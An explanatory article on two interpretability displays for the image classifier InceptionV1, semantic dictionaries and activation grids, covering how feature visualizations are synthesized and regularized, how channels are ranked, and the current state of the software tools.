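# Semantic dictionaries and activation grids: picturing what a hidden layer detects at each image position

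## Background: hidden layers, activation vectors and the two displays

Semantic dictionaries and activation grids are two ways to display what a neural network detects in an image partway through classifying it. An image classifier takes in a photograph and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "Labrador retriever" or "tiger cat". The hidden layers are the stages of computation in between, and each produces a large block of numbers. These numbers are harder to interpret than pixel colors or class probabilities, and both displays are meant to make their meaning clear by turning them into pictures.

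A semantic dictionary ranks the detectors that responded most strongly at one place in the photograph and shows each as a picture of what it responds to. An activation grid shows one synthetic picture for each place in the photograph, arranged in the same layout as the original. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) presented both displays, and the team released code for them as notebooks for Lucid, a software library for visualizing neural networks.

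### A layer as a block of numbers

The displays were developed on one network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described its design, and the network won the classification task in that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognizing what photographs contain. Its input is a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, with three per pixel for red, green and blue. It computes a score, called a logit, for each of 1,000 classes, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities. Olah and colleagues chose InceptionV1 because its detectors seemed unusually meaningful to people, though they did not know why. Much of what follows is therefore based on a network that seemed easier to interpret than most.

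InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each layer runs the same detectors, called channels, at every position of the image. Each channel has a set of weights learned during training. The network applies these weights to a small patch of the previous layer's output, adds up the result, and replaces a negative total with zero. The final number is the channel's activation at that position, and a larger activation means a stronger response. Because the weights are the same at every position, a channel for dog snouts responds to a snout in the upper left corner just as it does to one in the lower right.

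The running example is mixed4d, a layer in the middle of the network. Like the other layers whose names begin with "mixed", it is an Inception block, which runs four branches side by side. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multi-Branch Networks (GoogLeNet)* explains that three of the branches use windows of 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5, and the fourth takes the local maximum of its input before recombining the channels. All four produce outputs of the same height and width, so the block can stack them along the channel axis. In mixed4d the branches contribute 112, 288, 64 and 64 channels, for a total of 528. The layer has 14 by 14 positions, or 196, so a single photograph produces 196 × 528 = 103,488 activations in it.

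The other layers have different proportions. The sizes below come from Szegedy and colleagues. The examples of what channels respond to come from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which has a picture for every channel in these layers.

| Layer | Positions | Channels | Activations per image | What channels respond to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 200,704 | small patches of texture |
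| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 376,320 | more complex textures, still local |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 | bookshelves, dog eyes, text |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 | architecture, trees, billiard balls |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 | wheels, palm trees, dogs on leashes |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | 103,488 | dog snouts, snake heads, restaurant dishes |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | 163,072 | turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros |
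| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | 40,768 | candles, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 50,176 | little that a viewer can name |

Layers further down the table have fewer positions and more channels, so they record location more coarsely and distinguish kinds of things more finely. At mixed4d, the channels already respond to recognizable parts of animals and objects, and the 196 positions are still enough to tell a dog's ear from its paw. Around this depth, some channels also start responding to several unrelated things, which complicates both displays.

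Neighboring positions in mixed4d sit 16 pixels apart in the input photograph, but each position's receptive field, the region that can affect its activations, is much wider than that, so the receptive fields of neighbors overlap heavily. An ear can therefore raise activations at positions beside it.

The block has two spatial axes, x and y, and one channel axis, z. Olah and colleagues picture it as a cube and distinguish three natural ways to slice it:

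- Fix all three coordinates and what remains is one number, the activation of a single neuron. A neuron, strictly, is one channel at one position, and mixed4d has 103,488 of them.
- Fix x and y and what remains is a column of 528 numbers, the activation vector at that position. It records everything the layer detected there.
- Fix z and what remains is a sheet of 14 by 14 numbers. It records where in the photograph one channel responded, and how strongly.

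Researchers often write "neuron" when they mean a whole channel. This is harmless when they are describing what a detector responds to, but confusing if the position of the response in the image matters. Both displays start from the activation vector.

### Feature visualizations and pixel heatmaps

An activation vector by itself is nearly useless to a human reader. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in a blog post also called *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, say that learning that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" does not help even an expert. Learning that the floppy ear detector fired is more helpful, but someone first has to find out what the channel responds to.

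Both displays use feature visualization, in which an optimization procedure starts from noise and synthesizes an image that strongly activates a chosen channel. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) prefer such images to a search through real photographs because a photograph contains both the thing that activates the channel and whatever usually accompanies it. A synthetic image is more likely to isolate the cause. The procedure can also target a combination of channels, which makes activation grids possible.

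A picture of a single channel depends only on the network, so it is the same whether the input photograph shows a dog or a bus. The information about a particular photograph comes from the activations.

A more familiar display is the pixel heatmap, or saliency map, an overlay on the input photograph that highlights the pixels that most affected the score of one output class. For the class "Labrador retriever", it might highlight the area around a dog's head. Heatmaps belong to attribution, the family of methods that estimate how much each part of an input or a network contributed to an output. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert treat attribution and feature visualization as the two main threads of interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A heatmap shows which locations mattered but not what the hidden layers detected there. Semantic dictionaries and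 activation grids address that gap.

### The two displays on one photograph

Lucid's notebooks demonstrate both displays on the same photograph, a puppy next to a kitten, and at the same layer, mixed4d.

To make the semantic dictionary, the code runs the photograph through InceptionV1 and takes the activation vector at the position under the viewer's cursor. It sorts the 528 channels by activation and shows the feature visualizations of the top four, each with a bar showing the size of its activation. When the cursor is over a dog's head, some of the pictures might look like a floppy ear, a snout or fur. The ranking changes as the cursor moves to other positions.

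The code in *Activation Grids*, the Lucid notebook for the other display, takes all 196 activation vectors at once and synthesizes one new image for each, with the whole vector as the target instead of a single channel. It then tiles the images in 14 rows of 14. The puppy and the kitten appear in this mosaic roughly where they were in the original image, but made of synthetic fragments.

The difference is easiest to state with a little notation. Let *a*₁ to *a*₅₂₈ be the activations at one position, and let *e*ₖ be the direction in which channel *k* alone is active. The activation vector is then a sum:

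*v* = *a*₁*e*₁ + *a*₂*e*₂ + … + *a*₅₂₈*e*₅₂₈

A semantic dictionary shows one picture for each of the largest terms of this sum, while an activation grid shows a single picture of the joint effect of all the parts of *v*.

An image synthesized for several channels together can look very different from the channels' separate images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a channel that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics, and the image they synthesized for the sum was a black-and-white mosaic. A semantic dictionary would have shown the two channels separately, and the viewer would have had to imagine the combination. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which builds on activation grids, compares channels to letters of the alphabet. The 26 letters are enough to write any English word, but a person who wants to know which ideas English can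 express will learn more from words than from letters.

The grid is the better display for some purposes, but it merges channels, so a viewer can't tell from a picture alone which channels produced it. A picture of a furry ear might come from one channel that responds to furry ears, or from an ear channel and a fur channel active together. The dictionary distinguishes these cases because it shows channels separately, with a number for each. However, it shows only a small share of the activations. A viewer who read four entries at each of the 196 positions would see 784 of 103,488 activations, less than one percent. Many of the rest are probably close to zero, so the loss is smaller than the percentage suggests, but the display doesn't show how much smaller.

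### Why pictures and not words

Olah and colleagues argue against labels such as "floppy ear" because they lose information, although a label would take up less room than a picture and anyone could read it at a glance. InceptionV1 has several channels that respond to floppy ears, and these appear to differ in how far the ear droops, how long it is and what surrounds it. If each were labelled "floppy ear", a viewer could not tell that they are different detectors.

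Other patterns are familiar to the eye but have no short name. The authors give the example of the column of glittering light that the sun makes on rippled water. A network may also have learned to detect regularities that correspond to no human idea, and any label for these would be wrong. More generally, the authors argue that examples should be in the medium the network works with, such as audio clips for a network that processes sound.

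Other researchers do label channels with words. Bau Lab's course page *Neuron Interpretation* describes how they do this for a network that classifies scenes. For each channel, the researchers mark the areas of the test images where its activation is in the top 1 percent of its range of responses. A separate segmentation model, which outlines objects and materials in images, marks the areas that contain a given concept, such as a plane, a head or fur. The researchers then match the channel to concepts using the intersection over union, which is the area where the two markings overlap divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

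This kind of label comes with a score, so other people can check it, while a feature visualization has no such score. However, the method can only assign concepts that the segmentation model can already recognize. If that model doesn't distinguish long drooping ears from short ones, all the floppy-ear channels will get the same word, which is the loss that Olah and colleagues warn about.

Their argument that labels lose detail seems right, but people who look at pictures may lose it too. Someone who looks at a feature visualization has to decide what it depicts, and will usually decide in words. The paper uses such labels itself when it describes "floppy ear", "dog snout" and "fur" detectors. The finer detail is still in the picture, but the viewer has to look again to notice it.

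### Where the displays came from

Both displays descend from DeepDream, the 2015 program known for filling photographs with eyes and dog faces. Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer at Google in Zurich, invented it while trying to find out what goes on in the hidden layers. Arthur I. Miller's article *DeepDream* dates the discovery to the early hours of May 18, 2015. A group at Oxford had already reconstructed blurry versions of photographs from such layers. Mordvintsev stopped the computation at a middle layer, changed the photograph to strengthen whatever the layer had detected, and repeated the step. His first test image also showed a cat and a dog, but he used only the cat. The network, whose training images included 118 breeds of dog, gave the cat canine features and extra eyes on its haunches.

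In June 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka presented the technique in *Inceptionism* as a way to check what a network has learned. When they synthesized images for the class "dumbbell", the dumbbells had a muscular arm attached, presumably because the training photographs had rarely shown a dumbbell without an arm. Two weeks later they released their code in a second post, *DeepDream* (2015), and artists began using it.

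DeepDream alters the photograph and amplifies a whole layer at once, so its output does not separate the layer's detectors or show how strongly each responded. In the same year, Mordvintsev also built interface demonstrations that combined feature visualizations with activations and with dimensionality reduction, which compresses many numbers into a few. The contribution notes in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* trace many of the article's ideas to him. Chris Olah generalized the work in early 2017 and added attribution.

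In November 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published their article on feature visualization, together with the catalog of pictures for InceptionV1's channels. Olah and Satyanarayan later said that this work did not connect the individual detectors to what the network does in practice. The March 2018 article made that connection by pairing the pictures with the activations from a particular photograph. Ian Johnson and Olah coined the name "semantic dictionaries" for these pairings.

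Lucid is no longer under development, but the format is still in use. According to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, Lucid's repository is archived and was last changed in February 2023. A personal project called *dino viz* applies the format to DINOv3, a more recent vision model. Below a photograph of a path through a redwood forest, it shows the most active features in order of strength. These features replace the channels used in 2018. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network trained to rewrite a model's activation vectors as sums of a few features from a large learned set.

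## Building a semantic dictionary for one image position

Most of the work in building a semantic dictionary is synthesizing a picture for each channel in the layer, 528 for mixed4d, before analyzing any photographs. After that, each photograph needs only one run through the network and a sort of the channels by their activation at the chosen position.

### Synthesizing a picture of one channel

A channel's picture is the solution to an optimization problem. Let *a*ₖ(*x*, *y*) be the activation of channel *k* at position (*x*, *y*), and let *N* be the number of positions. The procedure looks for the image *I* that makes the channel's mean activation as large as possible:

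*M*ₖ(*I*) = (1/*N*) Σ *a*ₖ(*x*, *y*), summed over all positions

The search starts from an image of random noise. The network computes its activations for this image, and backpropagation, the method that also computes weight changes during training, then gives the gradient. For each number in the image, the gradient measures how much a slight increase would raise *M*ₖ. The procedure moves the whole image a small step in that direction and repeats:

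*I* ← *I* + η · ∂*M*ₖ/∂*I*

Here η is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes, which is the reverse of training. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that the problem is non-convex, meaning it can have many separate peaks, so gradient ascent finds a local maximum at best. Different starting noise can lead to a different picture of the same channel.

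The same procedure works for other targets. Optimizing for a single neuron produces the pattern in one spot. Optimizing for a channel's mean activation tends to repeat the pattern across the picture, because it raises the mean wherever it appears. For output classes, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report in *Feature Visualization* that optimizing logits gives better pictures than optimizing probabilities. The easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely, which does not require an image of the class.

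The code in Lucid's notebook on diversity targets a channel's value before the network replaces negative totals with zero, probably to help the optimization get started. On random noise, a specialized channel may have a negative total at every position. Its activation would then be zero everywhere, and the gradient would give no direction for changing the image.

### Why the first results are noise

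The procedure described so far produces unusable pictures that look something like television static. They are full of fine patterns that activate the channel very strongly but appear in no photograph. These patterns are high-frequency, which means that brightness and color change sharply from one pixel to the next. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small, specially computed changes that make a classifier fail.

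Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they do not fully understand why the patterns form, but they identify one likely cause. Some layers move their window across the image two pixels at a time, or keep only the largest value in each window. When the gradient passes back through such a layer, some pixels receive more of it than their neighbors, which produces a checkerboard. Each optimization step adds a little of that checkerboard to the image.

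One remedy is to penalize high frequencies. The code either subtracts a penalty for differences between neighboring pixels, known as total variation, or blurs the image slightly after every step. Blurring penalizes higher frequencies more. Both methods also weaken edges, which are high-frequency too but may be what the channel responds to. A bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas but preserves edges, does slightly better.

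Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step, and the code computes the gradient for the altered version. Moving the image by a pixel or two disrupts a noise pattern that depends on the exact alignment of pixels, but leaves a feature such as a floppy ear recognizable. Over many steps, the patterns that survive these changes build up.

The biggest technical contribution of the 2017 article, according to its own notes, concerns the coordinates in which the climb takes place. An image is usually a table of pixel values, but it is also a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform converts one description into the other. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the method as

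*I* = *F*⁻¹(*w* · *z*)

where *z* is the set of numbers that the optimizer changes, *w* is a fixed weight for each frequency, and *F*⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels. The low frequencies get larger weights because they carry most of the energy in ordinary photographs.

A simple choice of weights is *w* = 1/*f*, where *f* is the frequency. The gradient with respect to *z* contains one factor of *w*, and converting the step in *z* back into an image multiplies it by *w* again. A plain gradient step therefore changes each wave in proportion to 1/*f*². A wave with 100 cycles across the image grows 10,000 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle if the gradient is equally strong for both. With Adam, an optimizer that evens out the step sizes, the factor is nearer 100. Fine detail can still form if the gradient consistently points toward it, which is the main advantage over a penalty.

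Colors need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. The method uses color coordinates that remove this correlation, as measured in the training images. This is why the whole parameterization is called "decorrelated."

It is not clear whether the new coordinates only speed up gradient ascent or also lead it to different local maxima. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give evidence for both. Ordinary gradient ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so it may just be slow. But the new coordinates seem to reduce noise even when no other method of reducing it is used.

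The final recipe combines the Fourier coordinates with random transformations and runs Adam for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step the code pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" avoids using a learned prior, which would restrict the search to images that a second, generative network rates as realistic. Learned priors give the most photorealistic pictures, but a viewer can't tell which parts come from the channel and which from the generative network. This would be a serious problem in a semantic dictionary, where an ear in the picture is supposed to be evidence that the channel responds to ears.

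Researchers still use these remedies. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that optimization without the 2017 recipe often produces high-frequency artifacts, and applies the recipe to directions that stand for concepts such as "pool table" and "horse". *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations to picture the features of a sparse autoencoder.

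### Deeper networks

The 2017 recipe works well on InceptionV1, but Fel and colleagues report that it fails on modern architectures however many transformations they add. They synthesized pictures for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On average, these pictures had far more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs did. The researchers suggest that the extra weight on low frequencies stops working in very deep networks.

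Their alternative is magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO). Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of real photographs and lets the optimizer change only the phases. The authors cite psychological experiments in which people recognized objects mainly by phase. Since the magnitudes can't drift toward noise, the method needs only two transformations, random crops and added noise.

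To test MACO, they synthesized pictures of output classes with both MACO and the Fourier method, then showed them to six other classifiers. When the pictures came from a ResNetV2 network, a DenseNet classifier recognized the intended class in 93 percent of the MACO pictures and 25 percent of the Fourier pictures. MACO did better in all 18 combinations of source network and classifier. However, the test covers only output classes. A semantic dictionary needs pictures of hidden channels, and no such score exists for those.

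Fel and colleagues also found a trade-off between how natural a picture looks and how strongly it activates the detector. On the network FlexiViT, MACO's pictures raised the target logit to 5.12. Removing the crops, the noise and a transparency mask raised it to 11.7, but made the pictures look much less like real photographs. The researchers also point out that a picture may have to look unnatural to reveal something odd the network has learned. For InceptionV1, the original recipe works well enough that the choice hardly matters.

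### The diversity term

A single image shows one way to activate a channel, and there may be others. To find them, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert synthesize several images at once, optimizing them both to activate the channel and to differ from one another.

They need a measure of similarity that ignores where things are in the picture, and they take one from style transfer, the technique that repaints a photograph in the manner of a given artwork. For each image *p* they compute a table *G*ₚ, called a Gram matrix, whose entry for channels *i* and *j* is

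*G*ᵢⱼ = Σ *a*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) · *a*ⱼ(*x*, *y*), summed over all positions

The entry is large when the two channels respond strongly at the same places. The code then subtracts the cosine similarity of the tables, for every pair of images, from the usual objective:

Σₚ *M*ₖ(*I*ₚ) − λ Σₚ Σ_{q≠p} cos(*G*ₚ, *G*_q)

The weight λ sets how strongly the term pushes the images to differ from one another. For one channel in mixed5a, Lucid's notebook uses four images and a weight of 100. The ordinary picture of this channel suggests a ball, and the four diverse ones show several types of ball.

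The term can also correct a mistaken reading. Channel 143 in mixed4a seems to respond to a texture like fur, but its ordinary picture contains two eyes and some downward curves, so a viewer might conclude that it responds to the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse pictures all have the furry texture, but some have no eyes and one has upward curves. Photographs that activate the channel also support the fur reading, including one of a spoon whose color and texture resemble a dog's coat.

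In other cases the term reveals nothing new, which is also informative. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) got pictures of curves from every curve channel they tested, even with the term added to increase variety. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* uses the same check on channels that respond to a boundary between a finely textured area and a smooth one. All the pictures contained that contrast, which made the researchers fairly confident that nothing else triggered the channels.

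Pushing a channel's pictures to differ from one another can introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes. It may also group things unnaturally, for example by mixing soccer balls with golf balls where a person would separate them. The technique also reveals polysemantic channels, such as one in mixed4e that responds to cats, foxes and cars. The picture sheets that Lucid provides for its dictionaries have only one picture per channel, so a viewer who wants the diverse versions has to make them separately.

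### Synthetic pictures or dataset examples

A much simpler way to illustrate a channel is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the channel most. These dataset examples look natural and need no regularization.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert prefer synthetic images because photographs also contain things that do not affect the channel. *Learned Features*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives the example of a channel whose strongest photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball. We can't tell from the photographs whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both. An optimizer that starts from noise should add a ball only if it raises the activation.

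For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate channel 379 in mixed3b, a curve detector, show clocks. A viewer who saw only these photographs might call it a clock detector. But the channel's synthetic picture shows a bare curve, and drawings of plain curves also activate it strongly.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also value optimization for its flexibility. For example, it can show how an image would have to change to activate an additional channel, whereas a search can return only photographs that someone has already collected.

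But they concede that dataset examples have a big advantage in variety. A search finds many different images, including those that activate a channel only moderately, while optimization usually gives one extreme case. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses this variety by dividing the range from zero to each feature's highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and sampling photographs at random from each. It warns that looking only at the top examples can create the illusion that a feature has one clear meaning.

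This matters for semantic dictionaries because most of the activations they show are not extreme. The picture beside an entry shows what activates the channel most strongly, but the photograph may have activated it only weakly. For channel 379 the picture is still a fair guide, since weak activations tend to come from flattened or tilted curves. But that is only one channel in an early layer, and the channels in mixed4d respond to more complicated things.

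Each dictionary entry could show both a synthetic picture and photographs from the dataset. The photographs can test an interpretation based on the synthetic picture, as they did for the fur channel. In later experiments with human participants, people often learned more from photographs than from synthetic pictures, which is another reason to include them.

### From pictures to a display

The rest is quick once the pictures are finished. Lucid's notebook for semantic dictionaries stores all the pictures for a layer in one large image called a spritemap. Making a spritemap takes a few hours on a GPU, so the team published finished ones for eight layers of InceptionV1, from mixed3a to mixed5a.

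The spritemap for mixed4d has 22 columns and 24 rows, exactly enough for 528 channels. Counting from zero, channel *n* is in column *n* mod 22 and row ⌊*n*/22⌋, so the display can locate any picture from its channel number. Channel 484, which responds to wheels, is in column 0 of row 22.

When the user supplies a photograph, the code sorts the channels at all 196 positions in advance and keeps the numbers and activations of the top four at each. The display opens at the position with the highest activation in the layer. The code also lays 196 invisible squares over the photograph. When the cursor enters a square, an orange outline appears and the display switches to that position's four entries.

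Nothing needs to be recomputed when the cursor moves, so the display responds at once. A gray bar beside each picture has a height proportional to the activation. The pictures are 110 pixels high, and an activation of 1,000 gives a bar as tall as the picture, so an activation of 300 gives a 33-pixel bar.

The display always shows four entries, so even a patch of blank wall gets four sharp, colorful pictures. Only the short bars, drawn to the same scale at every position, show that the layer detected little there. The opening position can also give a misleading first impression, because it has the strongest single response in the photograph and is an unusually clear case.

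The display also leaves out whatever pushes a channel below zero, because the network replaces negative totals with zero. *Learned Features* reproduces a picture synthesized to make channel 484's total as negative as possible, and the picture seems to contain eyes. In the dictionary, an eye that suppresses the wheel channel looks the same as a patch of sky that has no effect on the channel.

### How many entries to show

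In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a semantic dictionary pairs every activation with a picture of what that channel detects. The method doesn't limit how many channels to show, but the paper's notebook shows only the four strongest at each image position. It would leave out a fifth channel even if its activation were almost as high as the fourth's.

Suppose the four highest activations at a position are 300, 200, 150 and 100, and each of the other 524 channels has an activation of 10. The four entries add up to 750 and the rest to 5,240, so the display shows 750 of 5,990, or about 12.5 percent of the summed activation.

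Squaring the activations gives a very different result. The squares of the top four add up to 162,500 and those of the rest to 52,400, so the display shows about 76 percent of the activation vector's squared length.

The weights that the next layer applies to the activations determine which figure is more relevant. If a detector in the next layer gave all 528 channels the same weight, the weak channels would supply 87.5 percent of its total. If its weights were random, with positive and negative values equally likely, the weak contributions would mostly cancel, and the four strong channels would account for 76 percent of the total's variance. Learned weights are neither equal nor random, so the importance of the hidden entries depends on the detector.

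A longer list would not help much here. Sixteen entries would raise the share of summed activation from 12.5 to 14.5 percent, and it would take 229 entries to reach half. It would be better to keep the list short and add one bar for all the omitted channels combined. The notebook has no such bar, so a viewer can't distinguish this position from one where the other 524 channels are inactive.

Real activation vectors probably have a smaller remainder than the invented one. Cammarata and colleagues found that channel 379 in mixed3b, a curve detector, was active in only 11 percent of cases, and that strong activations were exponentially rarer than weak ones. One channel is weak evidence about a whole layer, but if 11 percent of the channels in mixed4d were active at the example position, only 54 channels would have an activation of 10, and the top four would account for 58 percent of the summed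 activation and 97 percent of the squared length.

The number of entries could also vary from position to position. *Summit* (2019), a system that summarizes which channels InceptionV1 uses for each class, compares two rules for selecting channels. The first takes a fixed number, which *Summit* criticizes for including irrelevant channels when a single channel dominates and leaving out relevant ones when many are about equally active. The second goes down the ranking until the selected channels account for a given share of the total activation. *Summit* uses the second rule, with a threshold of 3 percent, because each channel's highest activation in an image often followed a power law, with a few large values and many small ones.

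*Summit* applies the rule to whole images and then combines the results for a class, so its threshold does not carry over directly to a dictionary. At the invented position, a threshold of 3 percent of the summed activation would give one entry, and 25 percent would give 79. A threshold of 75 percent of the squared length would give four. If all 528 channels were equally active, that same threshold would give 396 entries. The list would be useless, but its length would correctly show that no small set of channels describes the position.

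### Which channels to put first

The notebook ranks channels by raw activation, which may wrongly assume that an activation of 200 in one channel means more than 100 in another. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) points out that one unit may range from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10, and that the next layer's weights can compensate for this difference in scale, so a value of 1 in the first unit can matter as much as a value of 10 in the second.

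The paper therefore divides each unit's activation by the highest absolute value the unit reaches anywhere in the dataset. Ranking by this relative activation favors channels that are close to their own maximum, but that does not always mean the photograph is unusual for them. Some channels respond to almost every image, according to *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017), and these can rank high for most photographs.

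A third option is to rank channels by attribution to a class. The 2018 article defines this as the activation multiplied by the rate at which increasing the activation would raise the class's logit. The table compares the three options for the invented example's four strong channels, called A to D, and one of its weak channels, E. The dataset maximums and the rates are also invented.

| Channel | Activation | Highest in dataset | Relative activation | Change in logit per unit | Attribution |
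|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 1,500 | 20% | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| B | 200 | 400 | 50% | 0.010 | 2.0 |
| C | 150 | 250 | 60% | −0.004 | −0.6 |
| D | 100 | 125 | 80% | 0.030 | 3.0 |
| E | 10 | 11 | 91% | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Raw activation gives the order A, B, C, D, E, and relative activation reverses it. Attribution gives D, B, A, E, C. A list of the top few attributions would leave out C, the strongest evidence against the class, so a dictionary ranked by attribution should also show the most negative entries.

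Ranking units by relative activation can help explain a mistake. *Deephys* (2023), a tool for finding out why networks fail on unfamiliar images, ranks units this way. In one example, a network classified a photograph of brain coral as wool, and the top-ranked units were ones that normally respond to wool. The tool takes each unit's normal range from familiar images, so unfamiliar ones can't distort the scale.

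The relative ranking can put a channel first even if it matters little. Channel E ranks first with an activation of 10 because its activation never gets much higher, but it may have little effect on anything. The maximum is also unreliable because a single odd photograph can set it. Cammarata and colleagues instead measure activations in standard deviations, and some of their drawn curves reached 24 standard deviations above a channel's average on the dataset. Percentiles of each channel's own responses are another option, used by the labeling method on Bau Lab's course page.

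Ranking units by attribution is the right choice for a viewer who wants to know why the network preferred one class to another. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) selects units by their contribution to the prediction, then uses MACO to synthesize one image for all of them. But the ranking changes with the class and depends on an attribution method that may be unreliable.

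Raw activation is a reasonable default for a first look at what a layer detected. It needs no dataset or choice of class, and anyone with the network can reproduce it. Printing the relative activation beside each bar would guard against its main weakness with little extra work, since the channels' normal ranges need computing only once.

### Running it today

The original notebook no longer runs as written. It needs version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, and Lucid does not support version 2, according to its README. The README gives a one-line command for switching to version 1 in Colab, Google's service for running notebooks in a browser. However, Google's *Release notes* for Colab show that support for TensorFlow 1 was removed on August 11, 2022, and a reply in the forum thread *How to run old version tensorflow notebook on Google colab* confirms that the command no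 longer works. Lucid's developers are unlikely to fix this because its repository is archived. Someone who needs the original could try running it on their own computer with TensorFlow 1 and an old version of Python.

The closest replacement is Lucent, which Lim Swee Kiat adapted from Lucid for PyTorch, now a more common library in research. It includes InceptionV1 and can synthesize a channel's picture with one line of code, but its developers describe it as "pre-alpha".

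It is less clear whether anyone maintains Lucent. Its documentation describes it as under active development, but the last change recorded by Ecosyste.ms was in March 2025. The developer of a modified copy writes that the original seems abandoned and no longer works with Colab's standard libraries, probably because of newer versions of PyTorch and the image library Kornia. Lucent still works in a suitable environment, and *Probing the Probes*, a November 2025 paper, used it.

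Horama is a smaller PyTorch library from the researchers behind MACO. It offers MACO, a version of the Fourier method, and a function that starts from a given image instead of noise. This makes it the better choice for deeper networks. However, its developers recommend Lucent for code faithful to the 2017 and 2018 articles, and a third library, Xplique, for TensorFlow. Horama's stated requirement is Python 3.7 to 3.10, but Colab moved to Python 3.12 in August 2025, so users may need to set up an older environment for it too.

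Horama makes only the pictures. To turn them into a semantic dictionary, a user still has to write code to sort the activations and display the entries, but this is the easy part. The original notebook sorts the activations in one line.

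## Building an activation grid for a whole image

A semantic dictionary reuses the same pictures for every photograph. An activation grid's targets are the activation vectors of one photograph, so each new photograph requires 196 new pictures at mixed4d. The method is still gradient ascent from random noise with the same regularizers, but the objective is different.

### One picture from a whole activation vector

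Let *v* be the activation vector at one position of the photograph, and let *h* be the vector that the synthetic image produces at the same layer. The simplest objective is their dot product:

*h* · *v* = *a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + … + *a*₅₂₈*h*₅₂₈

This combines the objectives for all 528 channels, weighting each by the channel's activation in the photograph. A channel with an activation of 300 counts three times as much as one with an activation of 100.

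The dot product also equals |*h*||*v*| cos θ, where |*h*| is the length of *h* (the square root of the sum of its squared activations) and θ is the angle between *h* and *v*. An image can therefore produce a high dot product by activating channels in similar proportions to *v*, or just by activating a few of *v*'s channels very strongly.

Suppose a layer had only two channels, one for ears and one for fur, and the photograph gave *v* = (3, 4). One candidate image activates only the fur channel, with *h* = (0, 10), and another has *h* = (4.2, 5.6), in the same proportions as *v*. The dot product with *v* is 40 for the first and 35 for the second, so the optimizer would favor a picture of fur with no ears.

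*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* gives more weight to direction by multiplying the dot product by the cosine similarity, cos θ, *n* times:

(*h* · *v*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (|*h*||*v*|)ⁿ

With *n* = 1, the fur image scores 40² / (10 × 5) = 32, and the mixed image scores higher, at 35² / (7 × 5) = 35. A larger *n* widens the gap. With *n* = 4, the fur image drops to 16.4, while the mixed image stays at 35 because its cosine similarity is 1.

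The extra factor also penalizes a synthetic image for activating channels that are inactive in the photograph. These channels add nothing to the dot product, so the dot product alone doesn't penalize their activation. If we add an inactive wheel channel to the example, *v* becomes (3, 4, 0). An image with *h* = (4.2, 5.6, 7) still has a dot product of 35, although it may well contain wheels. Its score with *n* = 1 is only 24.7, because the wheel activation makes *h* longer and turns it away from *v*.

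Cosine similarity alone would not work, because it ignores the vector's length. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, point out that an image could score perfectly while barely activating anything. They use the combined objective with *n* = 4 to test which pairs of channels in InceptionV1 can be active together. In an early layer, they found two channels for stripes in opposite orientations that were very hard to activate at once, so some vectors may have no matching image. This matters less for a grid, where every target comes from a real photograph, although a small synthetic image may not have room for everything that produced the vector.

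### Whitening, and where to measure the match

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that whitening the activations can also improve the pictures, but offers no full explanation. Whitening rescales the space of activation vectors so that no direction is stretched more than another. The code in Lucid's *Simple Activation Atlas* multiplies the activations of every pair of channels and averages the products over many activation vectors. It then inverts the resulting matrix and multiplies the target by the inverse.

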